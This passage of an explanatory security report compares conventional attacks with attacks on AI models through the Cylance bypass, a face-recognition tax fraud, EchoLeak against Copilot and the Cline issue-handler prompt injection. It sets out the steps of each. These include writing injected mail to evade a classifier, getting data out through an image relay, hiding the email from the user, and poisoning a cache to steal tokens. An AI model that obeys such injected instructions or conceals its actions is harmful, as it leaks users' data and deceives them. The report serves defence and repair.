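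The attack was discovered partly by luck. Trend Micro (2026) reports that a bug in the March malware made it start endless copies of itself until the machine crashed. According to The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware that spreads through Kubernetes* (2026), the attack came to light when the package crashed inside a code editor, and Callum McMahon of the company Futuresearch traced the problem. Without that bug, the malicious versions might have stayed available for much longer.

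The October intruder controlled LiteLLM's repositories for 11 days before publishing anything. If the intruder had only taken model keys and left, LiteLLM might still not know about the breach. The company's first account says the intruder also deleted records of the release workflows, which limited what investigators could reconstruct. Conventional attacks can therefore go unnoticed too. CloudSEK told ITPro that they can be much harder for security teams to detect when a thief logs in with valid credentials.

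People have fewer ways to find out that a model has been manipulated. A successful prompt injection may leave only a strange answer and a tool call the assistant was allowed to make. A backdoored model gives normal answers until its trigger appears. There is usually no malicious program for outsiders to find and no public package to withdraw. A company whose assistant leaked one document also has less reason to announce it than a supplier with thousands of exposed customers.

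Public reports therefore probably overstate the share of attacks that are conventional, though nobody knows by how much. If companies discover and report half of all intrusions but only one in 20 manipulations of a model, a record of 100 intrusions and 10 manipulations would mean that 200 of each had occurred. The LiteLLM and Ray cases show that criminals attack AI infrastructure at scale through stolen secrets and missing logins, but no number of such cases can show how often criminals attack the model instead.

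## Attacks through the model, and attacks that combine both kinds of weakness

Attacks that begin with a model's mistake also occasionally become public. Researchers demonstrated two well-documented ones, on the antivirus product CylancePROTECT in 2019 and on Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025. Fraudsters in China fooled a tax platform's face recognition to make money. In 2026, an unauthorised release of the programming tool Cline reached real users, although the person behind it may only have wanted to prove that the attack was possible.

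### An antivirus model that trusted a video game

CylancePROTECT used a trained model to judge whether a program was malicious. Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of Skylight Cyber, a security company in Sydney, defeated it, according to TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*. In their summary, reproduced by the AI Incident Database, they explain that the model relied heavily on strings, the pieces of readable text inside a program file, and had a strong bias in favour of one game. They therefore copied strings from the game's main program and appended them to malware. The malicious code itself stayed the same, as a press report in the same database points out.

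The linear classifier described earlier shows why this can work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a file's suspicious features add 5 to its score and each of the game's strings subtracts 0.02. Appending 300 strings subtracts 6, so the score falls to −1 and the filter accepts the file. Cylance's model may have been more complicated, but any model that lets harmless features outweigh suspicious ones has this problem if an attacker can add harmless features freely.

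The method worked on all ten of the most common malware programs of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. Cylance disputed Skylight's description of the method as a "universal bypass".

SC Media traces the bias to Cylance's programmers, who had whitelisted (exempted) some of the game's programs, perhaps because the product kept mistaking them for malware. People write whitelists by hand, which makes the case harder to classify. But an exemption for exact copies of the game's files would not have covered malware with some of the game's text attached, so the exemption presumably worked by resemblance, using the same kinds of features that the model scored. Ashkenazy and Zini also chose their strings because of how the product scored them, so the attack is best classed as ML-specific.

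Loeb (2019) reports in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'* that Skylight published its findings on 18 July 2019 without warning Cylance first. In a note for the CERT Coordination Center, Spring records that Cylance had patched the product by 21 July. Customers received the patch automatically. Cylance told the centre that it had fully fixed the flaw, but its statement doesn't describe the change. Removing the game's special treatment would have stopped this set of strings from working, but another set might have worked if the model still relied heavily on text that anyone can append.

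The attack required a copy of the product to practise on and skill in reverse engineering, which means working out how a finished product functions. CPO Magazine notes that little work remained once the researchers had reverse-engineered the product. Anyone who learned which strings to use could have repeated the attack without understanding the model, so Skylight kept the game's name secret.

### Animated photographs and a tax platform

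Chinese companies issue official invoices through a platform run by the State Taxation Administration, which uses face recognition to check who is issuing them. Prosecutors in Shanghai charged two people, surnamed Wu and Zhou, with defeating this check. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*, which draws on a report by the Xinhua Daily Telegraph, gives the fullest account in English. The pair had been operating since 2018. They bought high-definition photographs and personal details on an online black market, then used an app to turn the photographs into videos of faces that nodded, blinked and opened their mouths.

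One suspect described using a special phone whose camera never started during the check, so that the platform received the prepared video instead. "The system accepted that I was in front of the camera," the suspect said. Vumetric's *Pair accused of turning photos into vids to crack tax dept* (2021) also describes the phone as bypassing its camera and the app as widely available. The reporter 袁 (2021), covering a press conference by the same district's prosecutors, mentions only "special technical processing" of the videos. The replacement of the camera feed is therefore well supported, though all these accounts trace back to one prosecution.

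The fake invoices that a shell company issued to its clients had a total face value of 500 million yuan, or $76.2 million. Raff and colleagues write that the criminals obtained $77 million, but they appear to have confused the invoices' face value with the criminals' earnings. If the clients paid 2% of each invoice's value (an invented rate), the group would have earned about $1.5 million.

Defeating the check was also cheap. Splaitor's *China’s Facial Recognition System*, a minor website's summary of the Xinhua Daily Telegraph's report, says a stolen identity cost 30 to 250 yuan ($5 to $38). According to 袁, the defendants used the same method to get other people past face checks in apps for government services, security, payments and shopping. An invoice fraudster could therefore pay someone to defeat the check instead of learning how to do it.

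#### Why the fraud counts as a combined attack

A face check of this kind has to establish whose face it is and whether a live person is present. The system probably identified the faces correctly, because the photographs showed the people whose names the fraudsters used. But it accepted animated photographs as live people, and it had no reliable way to check whether the video came from a camera.

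The missing camera check is a conventional weakness, since a program of hand-written rules would also have received the false video. If a trained model judged the video, accepting the animation as a real person is a weakness of the model, and the attack combines both kinds. A better model might have detected the artificial movement, and a phone that could prove its video was live would have blocked the substitution. If the system only applied a fixed rule, such as counting blinks, the fraud was entirely conventional.

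The fraudsters could also have played their video on a screen in front of a working camera. That attack would have been purely ML-specific, because the ordinary software would have worked as intended. The reports don't say whether they tried it, but they went to the trouble of obtaining a special phone, which suggests that the phone gave them better results.

### An email to Microsoft 365 Copilot

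EchoLeak, Aim Labs' attack on Copilot, needed more steps. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Ravia (2025) explains how his team got past each safeguard.

| Step | What made it possible | Where the weakness lay |
|---|---|---|
| The email passes Microsoft's filter for injected prompts | The filter, a trained classifier, took the instructions for ordinary business mail | Model |
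| Copilot retrieves the email while answering an employee's question | Copilot searched outside mail together with internal documents | Access settings |
| Copilot follows the email and picks out sensitive data | The language model treated the email's text as instructions | Model |
| Copilot's answer contains an outside image address with the data in it | The code that removes links missed one way of writing them | Ordinary software |
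| The employee's browser requests the image | The list of permitted sites included a Microsoft service that fetches other addresses | Web settings |
| The answer doesn't mention the email | The model followed an instruction not to refer to it | Model |

The filter looked for text aimed at an AI system, so the team wrote the email's instructions as if they were for the employee and never mentioned AI.

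The email also had to turn up in a search. Copilot searches for material that resembles the employee's question, so it would rarely retrieve an email about a single subject. The team wrote one long email divided into sections on common workplace subjects and repeated the instructions in each. Questions on many topics could then lead Copilot to one of the sections.

Getting the data out took the most searching. The team first found a relay in SharePoint, Microsoft's document service, but it required the victim to accept an invitation to the attacker's site. They kept searching the permitted sites and found a preview function in Microsoft Teams that did not require this step.

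Ravia calls the attack "zero-click" because the employee didn't have to open a link, but the employee did have to ask Copilot a question that caused it to retrieve the email. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, describes Copilot as reading the message while it scans mail in the background, which makes the attack sound more automatic than it was. The attacker could obtain only what was in the model's input at that moment, such as the conversation so far and the documents Copilot had retrieved for it. This could include trade secrets, but not the whole document store at once.

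#### How new it was and how long it took to fix

*EchoLeak* presents the attack as the point when prompt injection stopped being theoretical. Willison (2025) sees it as an extended version of attacks that researchers had already found in a dozen products. Each of those products let a model read private data, exposed it to hostile text, and gave it a way to send data out. His view fits the individual steps better, since most of them exploit familiar faults. Aim Labs added a complete attack on a widely used product, which got past several defences at once and needed no click from the user.

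Adir Gruss, Aim Security's chief technology officer, told Goldman that the team spent about three months reverse engineering Copilot. They reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* gives its severity score as 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft attempted a fix in April, found related problems in May, and took about five months in total by Gruss's count. He considered this very long and attributed it partly to the time it took to find the right teams and explain the problem to them. Cylance had needed three days, but Skylight had already published its method, while Aim Labs published nothing until Microsoft had finished.

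*EchoLeak* also lists which fixes should stop each step of the attack. In its assessment, the measures that prevent the automatic leak are a stricter list of permitted addresses, tighter browser rules, a controlled relay for images, and human approval. All except human approval are ordinary web security measures. The assessment is theoretical, because the researchers neither reproduced the attack nor ran experiments. It is still plausible, since a browser that blocks requests to an address will block them whatever the email says.

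### Cline's automated issue handler

Cline is an open-source programming agent whose users report problems by opening an "issue" on its GitHub page. In December 2025, its developers set up a workflow in which Claude, Anthropic's language model, read and responded to each new issue. In *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account, Rizwan (2026) explains that any GitHub user could trigger this workflow and that Claude could run shell commands, meaning commands to the operating system. He compares this to giving every GitHub user access to the shell.

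The security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw and described it, as adnanthekhan, in *Clinejection*. The issue handler had no publishing credentials, so an attacker needed a way to reach a different workflow that did:

1. The attacker opens an issue whose title persuades Claude to install a software package.
2. The package runs the attacker's program during installation, before Claude can inspect it.
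3. The program fills the project's cache, a store of files that workflows keep for reuse, with more than 10 gigabytes of junk. GitHub then discards the genuine files, and the program puts altered ones in their place.
4. The workflow that publishes Cline's nightly test version loads the altered files, which send its publishing tokens to the attacker.

GitHub had made the third step much easier in November 2025, when it began to clear an overfull cache immediately instead of once a day. Willison (2026) likewise identifies the shared cache as the link between the two workflows. The tokens for publishing test versions also worked for publishing the versions that ordinary users install.

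Khan reported all this to Cline on 1 January 2026. He got no substantive reply to this or several later messages, so he published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials. But someone deleted the wrong token for npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages. Cline checked npm's management page, which listed no active tokens, and concluded that the exposed one was gone. LiteLLM later made a similar mistake with its master key. On 10 February an anonymous correspondent told Khan that the stolen credentials still worked. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied that it had replaced them all.

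On 17 February somebody used the remaining token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program.

#### How much harm the release did

The release left Cline's program unchanged but also installed OpenClaw, the agent framework whose advisories Suwansathit and colleagues studied. Likhith (2026) writes in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* that his company's monitoring flagged the release after 14 minutes. It stayed available for about eight hours, and users and automated systems downloaded it roughly 4,000 times in that period. That is close to the package's normal traffic. Endor Labs counted 418,545 downloads over the previous 30 days, or about 4,600 every eight hours.

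Likhith considers OpenClaw dangerous to install on someone's machine because it can run commands and read stored keys. But Endor Labs rated the impact as low and found that the release didn't start OpenClaw's background service. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day. Rizwan found no sign that anyone had accessed users' data.

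An attacker could have used the same token to deliver real malware to those 4,000 machines. Before 9 February, an attacker could have done more damage, because the same workflow exposed tokens for Cline's code-editor extensions, which have millions of users.

#### Whether the thief really used the issue handler

Rizwan explains how an attacker could have stolen the token through the issue handler, but he doesn't present evidence that the actual attacker did so. Khan noticed suspicious failures in the nightly workflow between 31 January and 3 February, with traces typical of a tool he had published. He called the issue handler the most obvious way in, but not a certain one.

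Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, gives evidence of how the attacker got in. He recovered a deleted issue from an archive of GitHub activity. The issue was opened on 28 January with an injected prompt in its title, and it closely followed tests that Khan had run in a copy of the repository and left public. Bargury investigated with an AI tool and couldn't recover the script that the prompt would have run, but the dates and copied wording still make the issue handler the most likely route. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* is appropriately worded, with the attacker described as having "reportedly" used it.

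Bargury thinks the attacker was a bug hunter, someone who looks for flaws in the hope of a reward. The harmless payload and the account's earlier activity fit this. A day before the Cline issue, the same account attacked a test repository belonging to the software company New Relic by conventional means. A workflow there pasted the names of code branches into shell commands, so the attacker gave a branch a name that contained a command. Whatever the motive, the attacker published unauthorised software to thousands of machines, which makes this an intrusion rather than a controlled demonstration.

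### Why the two repairs are not equally reliable

Three of the four attacks combine a model's mistake with a conventional software weakness. Fixing either could have stopped them, but fixing the model usually only lowers the attacker's chance of success, while fixing the software can reduce it to zero.

For example, when Khan tested Cline's issue handler on a copy of the repository, Claude installed the package every time. If better training had reduced this to one attempt in ten, an attacker who opened 20 issues would still have had an 88% chance of succeeding at least once, assuming the attempts were independent (1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88). Bargury found that the account behind the attack kept opening test issues for about three days. Without access to the shell, Claude could not have installed the package, no matter how many issues the attacker opened.

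| Case | Attacker's goal | Skill | Access needed | A repair that would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cylance | Get malware accepted | Reverse engineering | A copy of the product | A score that appended text can't improve |
| Tax invoices | Pass as another person | Using an app and a special phone | An ordinary user's access and bought photographs | Proof that the video comes live from a camera |
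| EchoLeak | Obtain company data | Months of reverse engineering, and knowledge of web security | An employee's email address | A browser that can't reach outside addresses through a relay |
| Cline | Steal publishing tokens | Knowledge of GitHub workflows, and a method copied from Khan | A GitHub account | An issue handler without shell access |

Only Cylance needed a change to how the product judged its input. None of the attackers computed a gradient on the target.

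### What the cases mean for the claim that conventional routes come first

The two demonstrations are poor evidence of what attackers prefer. Skylight and Aim Labs set out to find flaws in AI products, and neither needed to profit from an attack. A criminal who wanted one company's files would be unlikely to spend three months studying Copilot when a phishing email might obtain an employee's password. That research is easier to justify if the attack can be used against many companies. *EchoLeak* reports that more than 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot by mid-2024. If the research cost $150,000 (an invented figure), that would be $15 per business, although a campaign on that scale would probably alert Microsoft early.

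The tax fraud is better evidence, because the criminals were spending their own money. They fooled the face check with cheap photographs, an app and a phone, whereas breaking into a national tax platform to issue invoices would have required far more skill. They had started by 2018, two years before Schneier predicted that most attacks would go around the model. A single fraud doesn't refute that prediction, but it shows that criminals will attack a model when that is the easiest way to get what they want.

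The Cline attacker is the most informative case because the same account tried both kinds of attack within a few days. On New Relic it exploited a workflow that ran text as a command, and on Cline it exploited a model that did much the same. Both attacks require skill at finding places where an automated workflow acts on a stranger's text. The attacker seems to have chosen targets that suited this skill, regardless of whether they included a model. Copying Khan's tests also saved the attacker most of the work of developing an injection.

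In the combined attacks, attackers used both the model and the software around it. They got in through the model, or through its classification of a face as live, and how far they got depended on ordinary faults such as a shared cache or a permissive list of addresses. The claim that conventional routes come first assumes that attackers choose one or the other. Schneier was right that the surrounding software would matter a great deal, but that doesn't mean attackers would leave the model alone.

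Combined attacks are also easy to miscount. The official advisory on the Cline release, OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), describes a compromised token and an altered installation script. It rates the severity as low, lists no type of weakness, and doesn't mention the issue handler or prompt injection. The AI Incident Database begins its description with prompt injection. The same release would therefore be recorded as a conventional attack in a count of advisories and as an attack on a model in a count of AI incidents.

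## How repair differs for software flaws and learned behaviour

Cline's developers cut off their issue handler's shell access by removing a workflow. They had no comparable way to remove Claude's tendency to follow an instruction in an issue's title. Lohn and Hoffman (2022) described this difference in *Securing AI* when they considered how people should respond to finding a weakness in a trained model. Someone who finds a flaw in ordinary software usually tells the vendor, which issues a patch. Lohn and Hoffman expected this to work less well for models, because a patch may not exist or may remove only part of the weakness.

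### Repairing a software flaw

Suppose a program that companies install on their own machines has the fault that helped EchoLeak, so its code for removing links misses one way of writing them. A typical repair has five steps:

1. A programmer gives the code a link written in the missed form and finds the line that fails to recognise it.
2. The programmer changes that line.
3. Automated tests confirm that the code now removes the link and still handles other text correctly.
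4. The vendor publishes the new version with a digital fingerprint, a short value computed from the file, so that customers can check that nobody has altered it.
5. Customers install the new version. Their security teams can find machines that still need it by looking for the old version number.

A leaked key needs a different repair, but the result is just as easy to check. The owner creates a new key, switches programs to it, revokes the old key and then tries to log in with the old one. That login attempt would have revealed that LiteLLM never revoked its exposed key and that Cline revoked the wrong one.

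Some conventional flaws are also hard to patch. Lohn and Hoffman cite Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws whose fixes took a long time to arrive and slowed computers down. A patch also does nothing until someone installs it, and old software may never get one. Lohn and Hoffman write that the 2017 WannaCry attack hit Britain's National Health Service particularly hard because the service relied on old Windows XP machines, for which no patch was available. Attackers were still exploiting Ray's missing login in November 2025, 20 months after Oligo had publicised it.

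### Retraining a model

Suppose the vendor wants the language model itself to stop following instructions in emails. No single line of code causes this behaviour, so the developer has to train the model further on examples of emails containing injected instructions and the responses it should give.

*Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how Google defends Gemini in products such as Gmail and Docs. Google collects new injections from its own testers, automated attack programs, paid outside researchers and public reports. Staff reproduce each one and add it to a catalogue. A tool called Simula then generates variants, some for training and some for checking the result. Google also runs simulated attacks on its products with and without each new defence.

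Gavish says this training has made attacks succeed less often without making Gemini less efficient at routine work. He gives no figures, so outsiders can't check the claim. The variants come from attacks Google already knows about, so a model that resists them may still fail against a new kind. In the 2025 tests by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, attackers beat most of the published defences by adapting their methods to each one. Gavish writes that indirect prompt injection isn't a problem a company can "solve" and move on from.

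Testing is less conclusive too. The repaired link code either removes a particular link or doesn't, but a model may obey the same email only occasionally. If it resists n independent attempts in a row, the highest success rate p that is still plausible at the usual 95% confidence level comes from

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 100 failed attempts, the attack's true success rate could still be about 3%, which is enough for an attacker who can keep trying. The calculation covers only the emails the developer tested, and an attacker can write different ones.

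#### What retraining can cost

Lohn and Hoffman describe the winning entry in a competition to make image classifiers resist small changes to their input. The winning classifier needed additional training on over a billion images, its accuracy on ordinary images fell from 79% to 62%, and attacks still fooled it more than half the time.

As in Raff and colleagues' comparison, whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. Assume that attacks always fool the ordinary classifier and fool the retrained one exactly half the time, which is generous to the retrained one. If all errors cost the same, the two do equally well when the share of inputs that are attacks, a, satisfies

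0.17 × (1 − a) = 0.5 × a, which gives a ≈ 0.25

Retraining would reduce the total number of errors only if more than a quarter of all images were attacks. If a missed attack did ten times as much harm as an ordinary error, retraining would reduce the total harm only if attacks made up more than about 3% of images.

These figures are old, but the 2025 experiments on Magika, Gmail's file-type model, showed a similar trade-off. The loss varies widely with the task and the strength of the attack, so Gavish could be right that Gemini has lost little.

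Retraining can also create new weaknesses. Lohn and Hoffman suggest that a classifier trained to resist images altered to hide a tank might become easier to fool into reporting tanks that aren't there. Similarly, an assistant trained to ignore instructions in emails might ignore a customer's reasonable request for a catalogue.

Cost can also be an obstacle to repair. OpenAI found a bug that affected GPT-3, an early large language model, and decided that it wasn't serious enough to justify retraining, which would have cost an estimated $4.6 million. Developers can now often fine-tune a finished model instead of retraining it from scratch, but they still have to test the result.

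A model that adapts to its users is even harder to repair. If each company's spam filter learns from that company's mail, a message that fools one filter may not fool another. Lohn and Hoffman point out that a version number then no longer shows which customers are vulnerable, and one patch may not suit them all.

Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) take a similar view in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a preliminary draft NIST published in December 2025. They write that weaknesses in AI systems tend to be harder to identify, diagnose and document than those in other systems, and that some are inherent to the model or its training data.

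Some learned weaknesses are easier to repair. Cylance changed its antivirus product within three days, and Gmail made Magika much harder to fool by scrambling files with a secret key. Both had a narrower problem than the developer of a language model, because the model has to follow some instructions in plain English and ignore others.

### Whom to tell about a weakness without a patch

Telling only the vendor about a weakness does little good if the vendor can't remove it. Lohn and Hoffman therefore recommend telling users as well, so that they can restrict the system or stop using it. They contrast this with a British government policy of not disclosing flaws in software that is unsupported or "vulnerable-by-design". The policy's rationale is that fixing one flaw in such software doesn't make it more secure. Applying the same reasoning to models could leave users unaware of the risk they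 are accepting.

They also recommended publishing more working attacks, because security teams may have no other way to test their own models. They considered this fairly safe because attacks on models were unreliable outside the laboratory. For example, a pattern painted on a missile launcher to hide it from a classifier could fail if a single video frame revealed the launcher. That reasoning is weaker for prompt injection, because an injection needs to work only once and the Cline attacker closely copied tests that Adnan Khan had left public.

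### Limiting what a fooled model can do

David C advises designers to put most of their effort into fixed rules outside the model that limit what the system can do, regardless of the model's output. Google has such rules, including user confirmation, the removal of suspicious links, and limits on which tools the model can use in sequence. Gavish reports that staff can change these rules through simple configuration updates, which is faster than retraining. Some of these fixes block only a particular pattern of text, but a rule that stops the assistant from sending data out works however the attack is worded.

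Coker reports that OWASP gives similar advice, which is to minimise the number of tools, what each tool can do, and its permissions. For the company's email assistant, each restriction has a price:

| Restriction | What it prevents if an email fools the assistant | What employees lose |
|---|---|---|
| No internal documents while handling a stranger's email | The assistant collects company data for the sender | Draft replies that quote the right contract or price |
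| An employee must approve each outgoing message | The assistant forwards files unnoticed | Automatic replies when nobody is at work |
| No outside images, and only a short list of web addresses | The assistant hides data in a web request | Summaries of pages that correspondents link to |
| No changes to files or calendars after reading outside mail | The assistant deletes or alters records | Quick jobs such as adding a customer's meeting to the calendar |

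The first restriction applies the rule that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is handling. The Record reports that the rule's author acknowledged it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". An email assistant is worth buying in large part because it can combine outside mail with internal information.

Approval is less restrictive but depends on people paying attention. If the assistant sends an employee 40 approval requests a day and each takes 15 seconds to check, the employee spends ten minutes a day checking them. Someone who has approved hundreds of harmless messages may stop reading them.

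A company can recover some usefulness by dividing the work between two models, one that sees only the employee's request and decides which tools to use, and another that reads the email but has no tools. This prevents an instruction in the email from adding a new action to the plan, but the second model could still pass on a false detail, such as the attacker's bank account number. The assistant also can't do useful tasks that are requested only in the email.

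None of these restrictions stops an injected email from producing a misleading summary, such as one telling an employee that a supplier has changed its bank details. They also do little for a spam filter, because the attacker succeeds once a fraudulent message reaches the inbox. Where the mistake itself does the harm, Lohn and Hoffman suggest safeguards such as adding independent sensors, processing inputs before they reach the model, and collecting training data in ways that make tampering harder.

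### What official guidance asks for

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is a voluntary supplement to its code for ordinary software. In December 2025, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) adopted a European standard based on the AI code, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*, with nearly the same provisions.

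Many of the provisions repeat ordinary security practice. Organisations must keep an inventory of what they own, control access, check their suppliers, publish a policy for receiving vulnerability reports, keep logs and plan for incidents. Others deal with problems that come from training or from how models treat input:

| What ETSI asks of developers | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Document where public training data came from | They may discover poisoning only after training, if at all |
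| Control access to models offered over a network, for example by limiting the rate of queries | Customers may try to extract the model |
| Manage the risk of unused abilities, such as image input in a system that needs only text | Each ability gives attackers another way to reach the model |
| Tell the organisations running the system about threats that developers can't resolve | Some learned weaknesses have no repair |
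| Prepare for cases in which they can't provide an update | A weakness may remain while people use the system |
| Test a major update as if it were a new model | Retraining can introduce new errors |

The last item is a recommendation and the rest are requirements. Organisations must also tell their users when they learn of an unresolved threat, which is close to what Lohn and Hoffman proposed.

ETSI's most useful provision against prompt injection is an old principle that requires developers and operators to give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function. The company still has to decide what its assistant needs, and if it defines those needs broadly, the permissions could include all the access that EchoLeak exploited.

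ETSI also requires AI systems to "withstand adversarial AI attacks". No current language model can do this if it means resisting every prompt injection. A company could more plausibly meet the requirement by limiting the harm that a successful injection does. ETSI accepts that AI systems will still carry a higher level of risk despite such controls.

#### NIST's unfinished controls

NIST maintains SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls for US federal systems. In August 2025, it announced that it would adapt this catalogue to AI instead of starting again (Waters, 2025, *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems*). In January 2026, it published an outline for predictive models, such as one that forecasts machine failures (NIST, 2026). The outline assumes that an organisation already has the standard set of controls for systems where a breach would do moderate harm.

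The outline has 11 example controls. Five are in that standard set, including least privilege (giving each person or program only the access it needs) and vulnerability scanning. The other six, such as measures to stop data leaving the system, come from elsewhere in the same catalogue. NIST doesn't change the wording of any of the 11 requirements. Most of the material specific to machine learning is in the explanations, for example that each training process should have its own account with access only to certain datasets.

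A single explanation of weaknesses would be a poor guide to securing language models. NIST suggests checking input for system commands, much as software detects SQL injection. This can catch a database command hidden in a CV, but it won't reliably catch a polite English sentence asking for an interview.

NIST planned to complete the whole series, including volumes on language-model assistants and agents, in 2027. The project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, listed nothing newer than the January outline when NIST updated it on 20 October 2026. NIST renamed the project in that update because an executive order had told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

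### Which weaknesses to fix first

Some practitioners would fix accounts, software updates and suppliers before anything specific to AI. Assured (2026) reports that Baetz, from the company Cyberhash, thinks organisations that already struggle to manage accounts and separate their networks will probably find AI-specific risks unmanageable. This is one person's opinion, but NIST's draft also puts the ordinary controls first, since it assumes they are already in place.

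David C warns against putting off dealing with prompt injection, as many developers did with SQL injection. ETSI likewise requires organisations to assess AI security risks when they decide whether to create a system.

The right starting point depends on who can reach the model and what they would gain. The first two systems below are the examples in NIST's outline:

| System | Likely attacker | Possible harm | Where to start |
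|---|---|---|---|
| Model that predicts machine failures from sensor data | An intruder on the company's network | Missed repairs | Accounts, updates and network |
| Model that screens job applications | Any applicant | Interviews for unsuitable candidates | Accounts, with people checking the results |
| Gateway that holds keys to many models | Credential thieves | Large bills and stolen data | Accounts and suppliers |
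| Email assistant with access to documents | Anyone who can send an email | Leaked documents | Permissions before launch, together with accounts |
| Face check for issuing tax invoices | Organised fraudsters | Large-scale fraud | The face check and camera before launch |

Fixing accounts first makes sense for the factory model, because an outsider would normally have to break into the network before feeding the model false sensor readings. It also makes sense for the LiteLLM gateway, because making a model harder to fool could not have prevented either of its 2026 breaches.

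It is less obvious which weakness to fix first in the hiring model, because applicants can try to fool it without breaking into anything. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of 1,000 applicants a year hide an instruction in their CV and ten succeed, each wasting a $200 interview, so the company loses $2,000 a year. Suppose also that each year there is a 2% chance of someone using a stolen password to get applicants' personal data, and that such a breach would lose the company $500,000. The expected loss is then $10,000 a year, so the company should work on password security first, even though attacks on the model are far more common. It should still compare what each repair costs, since removing hidden text from CVs may be cheap.

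For the email assistant, the two sides of the dispute recommend much of the same work. Narrow permissions limit what an injected email can do, and what an intruder can do with the assistant's stolen access token. Timing matters more here than how the budget is divided, because the company can easily withhold a permission before launch, but staff will resist losing it once they depend on it. If the company waits until it has secured its accounts before considering injection, it may already have launched an assistant that strangers can direct.

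The face check is the strongest argument for dealing with the model before launch. Fraudsters used it the way ordinary users do, so better staff passwords would not have stopped them, and the tax authority could not remove the system's ability to issue invoices. It needed a better way to check that a live person was present, or another way to confirm identity.

David C adds that a language model may be the wrong choice for a system where the remaining risk is unacceptable. For example, a bank that can't accept a single fraudulent transfer shouldn't let a model that reads customers' emails approve transfers, even if the accounts are otherwise well protected.
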